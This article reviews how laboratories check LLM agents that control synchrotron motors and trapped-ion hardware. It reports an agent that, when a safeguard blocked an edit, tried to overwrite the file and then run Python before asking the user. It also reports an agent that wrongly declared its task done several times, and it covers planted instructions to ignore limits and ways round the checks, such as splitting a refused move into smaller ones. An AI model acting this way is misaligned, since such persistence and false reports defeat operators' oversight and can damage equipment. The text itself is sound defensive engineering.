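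These examples assume that the script measures at set times. If it waited for the final temperature before measuring, a faster ramp would also shorten the run and lower the timing part of the score.

A long script can hide a bad motor command in the same way. If one change out of 40 is wrong, such as a move to +10 instead of −10, the state match is 39/40 and the full score is 0.98. Van der Vleuten and colleagues say scores above 0.9 typically indicate a reliable solution with inconsequential deviations. But an average is a poor measure of danger because a single command can break the instrument.

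The strict test would reject all of these scripts, but it could miss others because it limits the mean and final temperature errors, not the largest one. If a script raised the sample from 250 to 300 °C for five minutes during a two-hour hold, the mean error would be only about 2 °C. The script could pass even though it would ruin the sample that decomposes at 260 °C.

The recorded changes contain enough information for a better safety check, and it wouldn't need a reference script. For the map scan, it could be as short as this:

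```python
LIMITS = {"sample_x": (0, 0.3), "sample_y": (0, 0.6)}   # mm

for name, value, time in trace:
    if name in LIMITS:
        low, high = LIMITS[name]
        if not low - 0.001 <= value <= high + 0.001:
            raise ValueError(f"{name} would reach {value} mm")
```

This check would reject the faulty map scan at its fourth point, where y reaches 1.2 mm. A similar check on the highest temperature and the fastest ramp would catch the heating errors. Like a ramp rate, the limits should come from the user or the beamline staff.

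### Simulation before an experiment

The simulator is now part of VISION, so a user can press a button to run generated code on simulated devices before sending it to the real ones. A new experiment has no reference script, so this run can't produce an EnvTrace score. VISION shows the user any errors and a list of the changes the script made. If the user asks, a second model (GPT-5 in the published version) compares the original request, the code and the changes, and writes a short comment.

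Rehearsing a script in simulation catches invented functions, typing mistakes and scripts that stop halfway, without moving any hardware. It also helps people who write their own scripts, because their first drafts often contain such errors when they have only a few days of beam time. A user who reads the list of changes can also spot a wrong sign or a drifting scan. That list is nearly 40 lines long even for the 12-point map and would be far longer for a long experiment, so an automatic check on the limits would help here too.

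VISION can load the latest recorded settings from the real beamline into the simulator, which partly solves the problem of leftover settings. If the sample is really at x = 2 mm, the zigzag script will scan the wrong area in the simulation too. Simulation is optional in VISION, but a trapped-ion experiment has made it compulsory for every script.

A script can run cleanly in simulation and still be dangerous on the beamline. The simulator doesn't model the thermodynamics of a ramp, so it can't show overshoot, a heater too weak to reach 250 °C or the lag inside a glass plate. It tracks motor positions, but van der Vleuten and colleagues describe no model of the space around the motors, so a simulated stage could presumably pass straight through a detector and finish its move normally. Commands to devices handled by the catch-all program have no effect in the simulation. If a script moved the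 beamstop, the piece of metal that keeps the direct beam off the detector, and the simulator didn't monitor it, the simulated run would show no problem.

The simulator also runs in real time, so rehearsing the 112.5-minute ramp would take just as long, and few users would accept that delay during scarce beam time. Speeding up the simulated heater would shorten the rehearsal, but users could then no longer tell from it whether the script waits long enough.

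Adding more physics to the simulation would help with some of these problems. *Controlling a digital twin of the CEBAF injector from EPICS* (2026) describes a simulator that calculates how magnets steer a particle beam. It presents the results through EPICS, so that methods developed on the simulator can later run on the real accelerator through the same interface. A heating stage needs a much simpler model, since a few lines of code can make a simulated temperature lag behind its set-point and overshoot it.

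Making the simulated devices fail on purpose would be just as useful. If the simulated heater stopped at 231 °C, a waiting loop without a timeout would hang in the simulation instead of during an overnight experiment. A simulated sensor that returned "not a number" would expose a waiting loop that responds to that value by measuring immediately. EnvTrace's simulated motors and heater normally do what the script tells them, and most protective code makes no difference when devices work correctly.

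*Virtual commissioning of the Korea Light Source Hard X-ray Nanoprobe beamline* (2026) describes HANBIT, another beamline assistant, which lets staff rehearse experiments on simulated EPICS devices years before the beamline receives its first X-rays in 2029. An automatic check found that its language model chose the expected actions in 98.2% of 228 test requests, but two experienced beamline scientists who reviewed the same responses accepted only 67.3% on average.

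As with EnvTrace, many of the rejections were matters of preference. When a user asked the system to "set it up" for a measurement on iron, one reviewer wanted it only to prepare the settings and the other wanted it to start the scan. The reviewers agreed on just 66.2% of the responses, but the published figures imply that both rejected the same 36 or so of the 228, or about 16%. That is a better estimate of the real faults than either headline figure, and roughly nine times the automatic failure rate of 1.8%. The reviewers' reasons included missing parameters and safety concerns, which a test for the right action would not necessarily detect.

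HANBIT's developers also tested scripts from the simulator on real hardware, where they ran unchanged on a sample stage, a beam monitor and a very fine positioning stage. The developers have not yet validated fast detectors, most of the optics or recovery from failures.

Code that runs unchanged in simulation and on real hardware creates a risk, because nothing in the script shows which devices it will move. For the sample stage and the beam monitor, the developers only had to change a list of network addresses to switch between the two. HANBIT can also mix them, with 83 simulated motor axes and three real ones on the same network. The real axes belong to the sample stage, so a user who thought everything was simulated could confirm a script as a rehearsal and move a real sample. A laboratory with such a system should give the simulated devices different names from the real ones, or make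 the confirmation screen list every real device that the script will move.

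## Checks on motor commands at synchrotrons: APEXA, EAA and Lightfall

Three systems from 2026 check individual commands before they reach the motors, rather than testing a whole script in simulation before it runs. In all three, a language model works as an agent, calling a tool such as "move this motor", reading the result and choosing the next call. APEXA and EAA come from the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, and Lightfall comes from the Advanced Light Source in California. APEXA's checks run in the server that provides the motor tools, and EAA's run inside the tools themselves. Lightfall prompts a person to confirm large moves but relies on the motor controllers and separate safety hardware to protect the equipment.

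### APEXA's five checks

APEXA mainly analyses X-ray diffraction data, but 13 of its 61 tools control motors through EPICS. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes five checks that run before any of these tools sends a command. The checks are ordinary code, so the model can't skip them or get past them by persuasion.

The published description gives a numerical limit for only one check, which stops any move longer than half the motor's travel range. The examples below assume a stage with a travel range of 0 to 100 mm, a top speed of 10 mm/s and a maximum jog time of 5 seconds.

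| Check | Hazard | A command it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit switch | The stage is at the end of its travel, whatever position the software reports | Any move towards a switch that the stage is already pressing |
| Soft limit | The target is outside the permitted range | From 80 to 110 mm |
| Size of move | The target is inside the range but may be a mistake | From 20 to 90 mm |
| Velocity | The stage needs too much room to stop | From 20 to 30 mm at 50 mm/s |
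| Jog duration | The motor runs on without a target | A 60-second jog at 1 mm/s |

A move from 20 to 90 mm passes the soft-limit check because 90 mm is inside the range, but the size check stops it because the move covers 70% of the travel. A move from 80 to 110 mm covers only 30% and passes the size check, but the soft-limit check stops it because 110 mm is outside the range.

The limit-switch check matters when the software has the wrong position. If the motor has lost steps, for example, the software might report 60 mm while the stage is at 100 mm. A command to move to 70 mm then passes both the soft-limit and size checks, and the pressed switch is the only sign of the error. Rivers (2014), in *motorApp R6.8 Mclennan PM600 opposite limit datum search mode on linux-arm*, makes a related point about homing, the routine in which a motor finds its reference position. Until the controller knows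 where the motor is, the reported position may be meaningless, and so may any soft limit on it.

The velocity check limits the stopping distance. If the stage brakes at 50 mm/s², it needs 1 mm to stop from 10 mm/s but 25 mm to stop from 50 mm/s. At the higher speed, it could trip a limit switch and still hit the mechanical stop behind it.

The field list for EPICS's motor software marks both jog commands "careful!". A five-second cap on jogs would limit travel at 1 mm/s to 5 mm, provided the stop message arrives.

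Many ordinary mistakes pass all five checks. If a stage with a range of −50 to 50 mm is at zero and the model writes −10 instead of 10, the move is only 10% of the travel. The size check also depends on the length of the travel, not on the free space around the stage. On a detector rail two metres long, it allows a move of one metre, even if the sample is 10 mm away.

### What 0 out of 200 means

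Tripathi and colleagues tested the checks with 50 scenarios, covering eight types of fault:

- positions out of range
- limit-switch violations
- moves of more than half the travel
- contradictory commands
- planted instructions to ignore the limits
- rapid moves of several axes without an interlock
- invalid speeds
- runaway jogs

In every scenario, the correct result was to refuse with an informative error and send no command to the motor. The team ran the 50 scenarios with each of four models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini), for a total of 200 trials on a simulated EPICS controller. None of the trials produced an unsafe command.

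For comparison, the team removed the checks and put the same rules in a prompt of about 700 tokens (roughly 500 words). A dangerous command got through in 15 of the 200 trials (7.5%). Nine of these trials involved large moves, four out-of-range targets, one a planted instruction and one a multi-axis move. All four models failed at least once.

The zero is a software test result, not a failure rate. A fixed check returns the same result for the same command whichever model sends it, so using four models mostly tested the same code four times. Tripathi and colleagues write that the zero holds "by construction", and their published test reproduces it without any language model. The 7.5% does depend on the models. It comes from a single pass in May 2026, and newer models might do better.

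The suite also can't show whether the checks are too strict, because every scenario called for a refusal. A server that refused every command would also have scored 0 out of 200. Pulling a detector back from 20 to 90 mm to change a sample is routine at many beamlines, but the size check would block it. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the checks block legitimate moves. A laboratory should measure this before relying on the checks, because staff tend to switch off a check that interferes with their work.

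There are eight types of fault but only five checks, none of which compares one axis with another. Since the multi-axis scenarios still scored zero without a model, their commands presumably also broke a single-axis rule. The checks would not catch two motors making short, slow moves towards each other.

Another safeguard in APEXA was designed for data analysis but also matters for motors. The laboratory's gateway to the language models can drop a tool call without reporting it. When this happened, models described the results of calculations that had never run. APEXA now checks whether a tool ran, makes the model try again if it didn't, and reports that nothing happened if the retries fail. Without this safeguard, if the gateway dropped a call to move a detector out of the way, the model could then rotate the sample as though the detector had moved.

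Tripathi and colleagues have also written a benchmark of 58 beamline tasks, in which a task scores zero if the agent does anything unsafe. This avoids a weakness of EnvTrace, whose average score barely drops after a single bad command. They haven't yet published full results.

### Refusals and retries in EAA

EAA (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) runs experiments on an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source. Each tool that moves hardware has range checks inside it. If a position is out of range, the tool raises an error, and the agent reads the message and changes its request.

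Rejecting an out-of-range motor command and returning the allowed range to the model often works well. Suppose the user wants 5.8 mm, but the model uses micrometres by mistake and requests 5,800. The tool rejects the command with a message giving the range as 0 to 100 mm, and the model corrects the unit. The wrong command never reaches the motor, and an overnight run can continue without waking anybody.

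The message also shows the model which values the tool will accept. If the user asked for 110 mm, the model might request 100 mm instead and measure the wrong part of the sample. If the tool limits the size of each move, the model could split a refused 70 mm move into two 35 mm moves, each of which would pass. The log would show that the agent had recovered from an error, although the check had not served its purpose.

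It therefore makes sense for the agent's response to a refusal to depend on the cause. The agent can safely correct an invalid unit or a misspelled motor name. But if a tool refuses a move because it is unusually large, the agent should ask the user, because only the user knows whether the move was intended.

Retrying is riskier still when the tool doesn't reply. If the connection times out after a relative move has started and the agent sends the command again, the stage moves twice as far as it should. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, warn that the instrument may have accepted a request even if no reply arrives, and recommend checking its state before resending it.

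A model can also respond to a refusal by using another tool. EAA has tools that run Python and Bash (the command language of Linux), and a Python script could send EPICS commands that bypass the range checks. By default, a person must approve each run of these tools, while approval for the motor tools is optional. Users can also run the code in a container, a closed-off environment that limits access to files and, if they wish, to the network. Blocking access to the control network prevents the code from moving a motor.

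For some mistakes, EAA warns the agent but doesn't block it. To focus the microscope, the agent is supposed to scan a line across a thin feature, move the lens and take a new image, in that order. In one run, it repeated the line scan because the first had shown no clear peak. EAA issued a warning that the agent was free to ignore. This was sensible because a strict rule would have blocked a useful step. A warning is enough when the wrong order only wastes time, but the tool should refuse out-of-order commands when the order protects the hardware, as when a detector must move back before the sample turns.

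Range checks also don't catch wrong positions that fall within the permitted range. EAA's agent often reads coordinates from images, and Du, Luo and colleagues measured how accurately several models do this. GPT-4o missed a marked point by 32 pixels on average, while GPT-5 and two Gemini models missed by about 10 or less. Newer models are probably more accurate, but even a large error usually gives a position inside the motor's range.

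### Lightfall's generated tools

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control program that has been in testing at the COSMIC-Scattering beamline since early 2026. When the program starts, it generates its basic motor tools from the same descriptions it uses for its graphical interface, including the type and permitted range of each argument.

This keeps the agent's limits consistent with those on the screen. But if a description lacks a range, the generated tool lacks one too, and ophyd, which Lightfall uses, doesn't require position limits. The agent also gains access to new equipment as soon as someone installs its software, with no later step where a programmer would notice missing limits. Staff should therefore check the limits before they add a device.

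Lightfall requires a yes-or-no answer from the operator in the chat window before a motor moves further than a set distance and before an abort-and-reset. The agent can set devices and abort scans with a staff login, but not with an ordinary user's login. Lightfall records every tool call in the beamline's logbook.

In a session on 19 May 2026, the agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) ran a scan on the real beamline. A scientist asked it to measure the signal from a diode while two detector motors, one for rotation and one for translation, each moved over a range of 0 to 5. The request gave no units. The agent passed the ranges to Tsuchinoko, a program that chooses measurement points, and started the scan. After ten points spread over the area, Tsuchinoko chose each new point where a statistical model's prediction of the signal was least certain.

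The language model chose none of those positions, and a single tool call started all the moves. Pandolfi and colleagues describe confirmations for the agent's own calls but none for moves within a running scan. The best time to ask a person for confirmation is therefore before the scan starts, with the full range and units of both motors on the screen. Otherwise, a distance threshold may require confirmation for a single long move but not for a scan that covers the same distance in small steps.

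In another session, the agent made a mistake that a range check could miss. On 4 May, a scientist asked it to build a control panel for moving samples between a loading chamber and the main vacuum chamber. The agent had to match the scientist's names for the axes to the real motors. It marked one match as uncertain but assigned "LL Z" to the wrong device without a warning. The scientist corrected both. Otherwise, a button on the panel could have sent a sensible position to the wrong motor, and a range check would have passed it if that position was also valid for that motor.

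Later in the session, the agent tried to rename a label, and a safeguard blocked the edit. The agent tried to overwrite the whole panel file and then to run Python code. Lightfall blocked both attempts, and the agent stopped to ask the user. Renaming a label is harmless, but the same persistence could be dangerous if the agent were trying to move a motor, so a check has to cover every tool that can reach the hardware.

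### Whether tool checks count as protection

Pandolfi and colleagues state that the agent and its tools are "not part of the equipment- or personnel-safety envelope". They leave the protection of people and equipment to the motor controllers and independent safety hardware, which reject an unsafe command whoever sends it. Lightfall's confirmations and logs are meant to reduce mistakes and record who did what. Its developers haven't yet tested the confirmations under adversarial conditions.

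Tripathi and colleagues give the tool layer a larger role. They argue that laboratories must enforce motor safety in code, and they put that code in the tool server. Both teams agree that a prompt alone isn't enough, and the results from APEXA's prompt-only trials support that view.

The tool server checks only the commands that pass through it. Someone typing at a terminal can bypass it, as can a second program or a generated script that opens its own connection to EPICS. The server also checks each command only once, before the motor starts, so it can miss changes in the surroundings while the motor is moving.

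Du, Yin and colleagues, who include developers of both APEXA and EAA, take a position close to Lightfall's in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents*. They call the agent a "fallible operator" and recommend putting limits in the controller's firmware or the control system wherever possible, and using checks in the tools where it isn't or as a second layer. They also suggest a separate EPICS gateway for agents, a program that passes on requests to read values but lets the agent write only to process variables on an approved list. The gateway runs outside the agent's code, so changing that code can't remove the restriction.

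*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes another way to close the gap between routes. The coating machine's control program applies the same interlocks to the operator's panels and to the agent, so the agent can't start an action that a panel can't start.

Controllers also fail. In July 2006, one at the Advanced Photon Source drove eight motors past their limit switches and into their mechanical stops. According to a colleague quoted in Smith's *Motion control failure at APS* (2006), the controller board sent one step to every motor whenever it reset, and a faulty board's own watchdog could make it reset repeatedly. The motors moved at about four steps per second until someone cut the power. By then the X-ray beam had punctured a vacuum bellows, and the beamline lost three days of experiments.

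Checking commands could not have prevented this, because nobody had sent a command. Smith recommends an extra switch that cuts power to the motor drive. The facility already used such switches on some of its equipment. Another engineer in the exchange argues for placing the mechanical stops where a runaway motor can do no harm.

Lightfall's division of responsibility is safer, but only if someone has set the limits in the controllers. APEXA's checks are still worth adding because they can take account of the current sample and return a reason for each refusal that the model can use. A laboratory can test which layer enforces the limits by sending a slightly out-of-range command from an ordinary terminal, with the motor at low speed and the stage empty. If the motor moves, only the agent's tools were enforcing the limit.

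Dividing the checks between layers can also leave a gap. BAIT MCP, a tool server at the Advanced Photon Source, sends an agent's commands through the Bluesky Queue Server, which blocks device moves while a scan is running. The tool server has no step for human approval, because its developers expect the agent program to provide one. If the agent program's developers expect the tool server to provide it, the motors move without anyone's approval.

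### Collisions within the limits

Suppose a detector can move from 0 to 600 mm along a rail, and a sample stage can move from 400 to 1,000 mm along the same rail. The sample is at 500 mm, and the agent sends the detector from 450 to 550 mm. The target is inside the detector's limits, and the move is only a sixth of the detector's full travel. The command passes APEXA's checks and EAA's range check, but the detector hits the sample.

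Limits that never overlap would prevent this, but crowded beamlines often can't spare the space. Engblom, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Collision Avoidance Systems in Synchrotron SOLEIL*, describe a station near Paris with 41 motorised axes, where the mirrors, sample and detectors share much of the same space. The limit for one axis then has to depend on the position of another:

highest detector position = sample position − smallest safe gap

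With the sample at 500 mm and a gap of 50 mm, the detector must stay below 450 mm. If the sample moves to 700 mm, the detector can use its whole range.

At SOLEIL's MARS beamline, the motor controller constantly recalculates such limits for three axes of a heavy detector support. Engineers stepped a 3D model through the possible positions and recorded every collision. They then reduced the boundaries of the dangerous regions to simple equations that the controller could evaluate during a move. A check in the agent's tools could use the same equations, but it would need to keep running after the tools send the command.

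*SANS2D vacuum tank collision avoidance* describes an EPICS check at the ISIS neutron source on the distance between the set-points of four axes. This check would stop the detector in the example above, but checking set-points alone can miss a collision on the way, as in the Thales case. Suppose one carriage moves from 0 to 400 mm at 20 mm/s, and another ahead of it moves from 200 to 600 mm at 5 mm/s. Their starting positions are 200 mm apart, and so are their set-points, but the faster carriage catches the slower one after about 13 seconds. IBEX's *Collision Detection* proposes a fuller system for ISIS that would predict collisions between moving axes and update their soft limits.

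Path planning can avoid such collisions instead of just refusing the move. *Motion Planning for Triple-Axis Spectrometers* presents software that maps the safe combinations of two instrument angles and finds a route well away from obstacles. In a test, the software steered a neutron instrument around a rubbish bin. The paper also warns that machine-learning programs for choosing measurement points did not account for the instrument's geometry. Lightfall's scan carries a similar risk because the sampler spreads its points over the whole area. If the detector would hit something at a rotation of 4 and a translation of 4, the scan will probably reach that position eventually, because both values are within the requested range.

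All these methods rely on an accurate model of the equipment, which can become outdated when people move things. At one SOLEIL station, users can slide detectors along a rail by hand and install extra beam tubes. Sensors can detect objects that are missing from the model. SOLEIL's PUMA beamline uses proximity sensors and a light curtain, connected to an industrial controller that blocks the motors when something comes too close. Engblom and colleagues designed the signals so that a broken connection or a power failure also blocks the motors. The sensors sometimes flicker and cause false alarms, so the controller filters their readings.

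Cameras could cover a larger area. *Advancing from Automated to Autonomous Beamline by Leveraging Computer Vision* proposes using several cameras and a trained image-recognition model to spot collisions in real time. It proposes developing the system on a robot arm in a university laboratory before moving it to a Brookhaven beamline. A camera might capture a trolley left beside the detector, but the software has to recognise it in time for the motor to stop.

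## A trapped-ion experiment that simulates every script first

APEXA and EAA check motor commands one at a time, and a script that opens its own connection to the hardware can bypass these checks. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Duke University and the University of Maryland that checks every command in a script before any of it runs. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes new code for each experiment, including the sequences of laser pulses that make up the experiment. VISION's model, by contrast, mostly calls functions that beamline staff wrote.

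An ion trap uses electric fields to hold charged atoms in a vacuum. Lasers cool the atoms, change their state and make them glow so that a detector can read the result. The Duke trap held a calcium ion and a small molecular ion containing calcium, oxygen and hydrogen.

The laboratory runs on ARTIQ (Advanced Real-Time Infrastructure for Quantum physics), which combines Python software with timing electronics. According to M-Labs' *Getting started with the core device*, functions marked as "kernels" run on a separate controller instead of the laboratory computer. The controller's processor schedules each command, and dedicated circuits execute it at the scheduled time. The agent reaches ARTIQ through an MCP server, but connects only to a program called the safety filter, which sits between the agent and that server.

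### Four steps before a script runs

1. The filter reads the code without running it and rejects certain constructs, such as calls that would start other programs on the laboratory computer.
2. It runs the script in a simulator, which lists every hardware operation the script would perform.
3. It compares each frequency, amplitude, phase, voltage and digital pulse on the list with the bounds that the operator has set for that device.
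4. If everything is within bounds, it issues an authorisation token, which lets that exact script run once.

Suppose the operator has limited the signal that controls a laser's power to 0.65 of its full amplitude, and the agent submits this loop (the device names are invented):

```python
amplitude = 0.1
for i in range(8):
    self.laser.set(200*MHz, amplitude=amplitude)
    self.laser_switch.pulse(2*ms)
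    delay(1*ms)
    amplitude += 0.1
```

The only amplitude written in the code is 0.1, but the loop raises it on every pass. The simulator's list shows 0.6 at 15 milliseconds and 0.7 at 18 milliseconds. The last value exceeds the limit, so the filter blocks the whole script, including the six pulses that were within range. A range check in the driver would also have stopped the seventh pulse, but only after the first six had gone out, leaving the experiment half finished. Wang and colleagues report that the filter caught excessive values both in loops like this one and inside recorded pulse sequences.

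*Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (Riesebos and Brown, 2022) describes the simulator, which replaces each device's driver with a simulated one that accepts the same commands. When the script changes a setting, the simulated driver stores the new value and its time. Unlike EnvTrace, which only scores scripts, the filter uses the simulator's record of these changes to decide whether a script may run. A delay in the script moves the simulated clock forward with no real waiting, so long experiments finish sooner than they would on the hardware. Across a set of common experiments, the simulator ran 6.9 times faster than the hardware on average, although scripts with many closely spaced operations gained little.

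The filter doesn't use a language model to decide whether a script can run. The same script with the same bounds always gets the same result, and an operator can look up which value caused a refusal.

### Single-use tokens and blocking by default

A token is valid only for the exact contents of one call. If the agent changes 200 MHz to 210 MHz after approval, even while tidying the code, the token is no longer valid and the new version has to go through the filter. Two calls sent at the same time can't share a token either.

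When a script uses a device or command for which the operator has set no bounds, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person. The operator can then add the missing bounds or approve that one call. The filter does the same when it can't reach a verdict, for example because the simulator's computer is offline. A forgotten entry therefore delays the work, whereas in Lightfall a missing range produces a motor tool without limits, which could damage an instrument.

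Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the filter blocks undeclared devices. They describe it as doing so, but their table of its limits lists undeclared channels as out of scope and allowed through. A laboratory that installs the filter should check how its own set-up behaves by submitting a script that switches on an undeclared indicator light.

Some actions always need a person's approval. For example, turning off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions loses all of them and forces a full reload. An operator issues the tokens for these actions separately, can limit how many times they are used, and can revoke them later. The filter writes every call and decision to a log that the agent can't edit.

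### Calibration and magnetic-field compensation

At Duke, the agent built a working calibration in five stages. Each stage began with a short request, such as "Use the 729 nm laser to cool the ion's axial motion." The operator also supplied facts about the apparatus, including the laser angles and the magnetic field strength.

| Stage | Purpose | Result | Operator's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions down | Good enough for the later stages | None |
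| Spectroscopy | Find the laser frequency that changes the calcium ion's state | A fitted frequency, which later scripts used | None |
| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining vibration | On average 0.20 and 0.45 quanta left in the two modes measured | Take better data, shorten the sequence |
| Rabi flopping | Find the pulse length that switches the state | 4.97 microseconds | None |
| Ramsey measurement | Measure how long the state stays coherent | 904 microseconds | None |

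The agent's first sideband-cooling sequence took about 80 milliseconds. When the operator asked for a faster one, the agent rewrote it to use two lasers at the same time instead of in turn, which shortened it to 19 milliseconds.

The agent needed much more help with the next task. Mains electricity produces a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the calcium ion. The agent used the ion to measure this field, calculated an opposing one, and programmed a waveform generator connected to a coil to produce it. The ion's signal had first collapsed after about 180 microseconds without compensation. Compensation gave a coherence time of about 1.5 milliseconds, the same as the team got by timing each measurement to the mains cycle.

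Before reaching that result, the agent kept adjusting the strength and delay of the whole waveform long after this had stopped helping, and repeatedly declared that it had finished. The coil and its amplifier shifted each frequency in the waveform by a different amount, so no single delay could cancel all the shifts. The operator had to redirect the work several times. The team later asked the model most of the same questions in isolation, and it answered them correctly. The filter could not catch these mistakes because it checks whether a script is within the hardware's limits, not whether the experiment makes sense.

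The filter approved every script in a set of 631 realistic calibration scripts. Tripathi and colleagues' test of APEXA couldn't measure false rejections in this way, because it contained only commands that should be refused. If the 631 scripts were a random sample of future work, the rate of false rejections would be below about 0.5% (at the 95% confidence level). But they weren't random, and covered cooling, spectroscopy and similar sequences, which suit the filter well. A laboratory whose experiments react to measurements would see many more refusals. The team designed the filter to catch mistakes, not to resist an attacker, and found in an adversarial test that some deliberately evasive scripts could get past it.

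The 631 scripts ran through the filter on the Maryland system, which is built for ytterbium ions. The agent worked with the real control hardware there but had no signal from an ion. The test therefore shows that the software can be moved to another ARTIQ laboratory, but not that the agent could calibrate the experiment there. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, nevertheless describes live trapped-ion experiments at both sites.

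### Scripts that react to measurements

The simulator contains no ions, so it can't predict how brightly they will glow. It returns a photon count of zero every time. Suppose a script chooses its next laser pulse by looking at the ion:

```python
count = self.detector.read()
if count < 5:                                   # ion is dark
    self.laser.set(200*MHz, amplitude=0.3)
else:                                           # ion is glowing
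    self.laser.set(200*MHz, amplitude=0.9)
```

In simulation the ion is always dark, so the simulator follows only one branch of the script, and the list shows an acceptable 0.3. On the real trap, a glowing ion would trigger the other branch and lead to 0.9, well above the limit of 0.65. The first step of the filter therefore rejects scripts in which it recognises a command that depends on a measurement.

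Simulating every branch is rarely practical. Each two-way decision can double the number of possible runs, so ten decisions can give 1,024 and a hundred about 10³⁰. A loop that repeats until a measurement gives the required result has no fixed number of possible runs.

Trapped-ion groups often write such loops. *Spectroscopy using dipole-phonon quantum logic* (Qi, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Duke experiment that begins each cycle by waiting until the calcium ion is glowing at the expected rate. If the simulator always returned a photon count of zero, this loop would never end.

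The settling check in the repaired heating script is a loop of this kind, so a filter like this one would reject some code that protects an instrument. Moving the check into the driver avoids the problem, because the script that the filter reads then contains no such loop.

The Duke agent avoids the problem by reacting between scripts instead of within them. It runs a fixed scan, reads the results, and writes another fixed script with better settings, which also goes through the filter. This works well for calibration, where a pause of a few seconds does no harm, but it rules out experiments that must respond to a measurement within microseconds, such as resetting an ion according to the state just measured.

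A limit enforced as each command goes out doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to whichever branch the script takes. The two checks complement each other because simulation prevents a script with a predictable fault from starting, while a limit in the driver or the hardware stops a command that nobody could predict.

### Approved scripts that stop halfway

A script that passes simulation may also fail to reach its last line on the real hardware. An ARTIQ controller has to prepare each command before it is due, and it raises an error if it falls behind. Riesebos and Brown warn that their simulator can't reliably predict these errors because it doesn't model how fast the controller works.

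Suppose a script switches a laser on, spends too long on a calculation, and then tries to switch the laser off 2 milliseconds after it came on. The simulator lists a harmless 2-millisecond pulse. On the hardware, the command to switch the laser off arrives too late, the script stops with an error, and the laser may stay on. A device that must not be left on needs a watchdog timer.

Wang and colleagues say the simulator also doesn't yet reproduce every advanced feature of each driver, so the list of operations can be wrong for scripts that use those features. Someone setting up the filter could compare the simulated and real devices on every permitted command, using an oscilloscope and without any ions.

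### Wrong bounds and old approvals

The filter enforces whatever bounds the operator sets. If the limit should be 0.65 but the file says 0.95, the filter allows a script that sends 0.9. Limits that are correct individually can also be wrong in combination. If two lasers feed an optical fibre that can take 100 milliwatts, and each has a limit of 70, a script that runs both at their limits sends 140 milliwatts into the fibre. The operator can add a combined limit, but has to realise it is needed.

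The filter also evaluates each script only by its own commands. In a laboratory with a similar filter and a furnace, the two-line heating script would pass and run at whatever ramp rate the previous user left. Wang and colleagues consider leftover settings covered, since either the filter approved the earlier script or an operator chose the value. That is reasonable for limits that protect the equipment, which don't change from day to day, but not for samples, because a rate that was safe for yesterday's sample can ruin today's. Requiring every new set-point to come with a ramp rate in the same script would fix this, and the filter's list has enough information to enforce that rule.

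Tightening a bound doesn't affect scripts that the filter has already approved. To save time, the filter keeps a fingerprint of each approved script, and if the agent submits the identical script again, the filter issues a new token without simulating the script again. These approvals never expire. If the operator lowers the laser limit from 0.65 to 0.4 after fitting a more delicate component, a script approved earlier can still run at 0.6 until the operator deletes its approval by hand.

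Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because resimulating every script after each change would take too long during routine tuning. There may be a faster solution. Changing a bound doesn't change what a script does, so the filter could store the highest and lowest values each script sends to each device and compare them with the new bounds. That would take a fraction of a second and wouldn't depend on anyone's memory.

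### Instruments outside the simulator

The waveform generator in the magnetic-field experiment isn't part of ARTIQ, so the simulator has no model of it. The filter still blocks calls to it, but only a person can approve them. This lets a laboratory connect almost any instrument without first writing a simulation.

The value of the approval then depends on how carefully the operator judges whether the amplifier and coil can handle a waveform with many values. In a long optimisation the agent sends one waveform after another, which makes it tempting to approve them in bulk. A simple program that calculated each waveform's highest voltage and average power would catch the obvious mistakes before a person looked, and an amplifier that can't deliver more current than the coil can carry would make most of those mistakes harmless.

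### Values have bounds, rates of change do not

Wang and colleagues describe limits on values but mention none on how fast a value may change. A script could therefore move an output across its whole permitted range in a single step. On a silicon photomultiplier, the filter would allow both a slow ramp from 0 to 28.2 V and a sudden jump.

Other systems do limit changes. pacsys' *MCP Server* gives AI agents access to an accelerator's control system, and each write must stay within limits on both its value and its rate of change. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that steers laser beams by moving mirrors. The mirrors' control program allows at most 2 V per step, and the system reads back each new setting.

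The Duke filter could do something similar, since its list contains the time of every operation:

rate = |new value − previous value| / time between them

The first command in a script is the exception, because a setting has no value in the simulator until the script gives it one. If an earlier script left an electrode at −8 V and a new one begins by setting it to +8 V, the real change is 16 V, but the list contains only the +8. The filter would have to get the starting value from the apparatus.

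At Duke the gap probably threatens the data more than the equipment. *Adiabatically controlled motional states* (Qi, Reed and Brown, 2022), an earlier description of the group's trap, mentions electrical filters that smooth the electrode voltages. Their published cut-off frequency implies that a sudden step takes a few tenths of a millisecond to reach the electrode in full. The group's experiments change the trapping voltages far more slowly, over about 8 milliseconds, to avoid disturbing the ions' motion. A script that made the same change in one step would spoil the measurement and might lose the ions. Ovens, mirrors and high-voltage detectors are more easily damaged by sudden changes, so a laboratory that used the same script filter for them would need to add limits on how fast settings can change.

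### Withholding the atom oven and the oxygen doser

Wang and colleagues give the model no access to two devices. One is the oven, which releases calcium vapour into the trap when heated. Lasers strip an electron from some of the atoms so that the trap can hold them, and most of the remaining vapour settles on nearby surfaces.

Ballance, Goodwin and colleagues, who worked on similar ovens at Oxford, point out in *A short response-time atomic source for trapped ion experiments* (2017) that vapour pressure rises exponentially with temperature, so even a brief overshoot can release too much vapour. For calcium, going from 400 to 450 °C raises the pressure about ninefold. Their oven needs roughly 3 amperes to stay at 400 °C, but its controller can supply 20. Heating grows with the square of the current, so a script that set the current to 20 amperes would heat the oven about 44 times as strongly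 as 3 amperes does.

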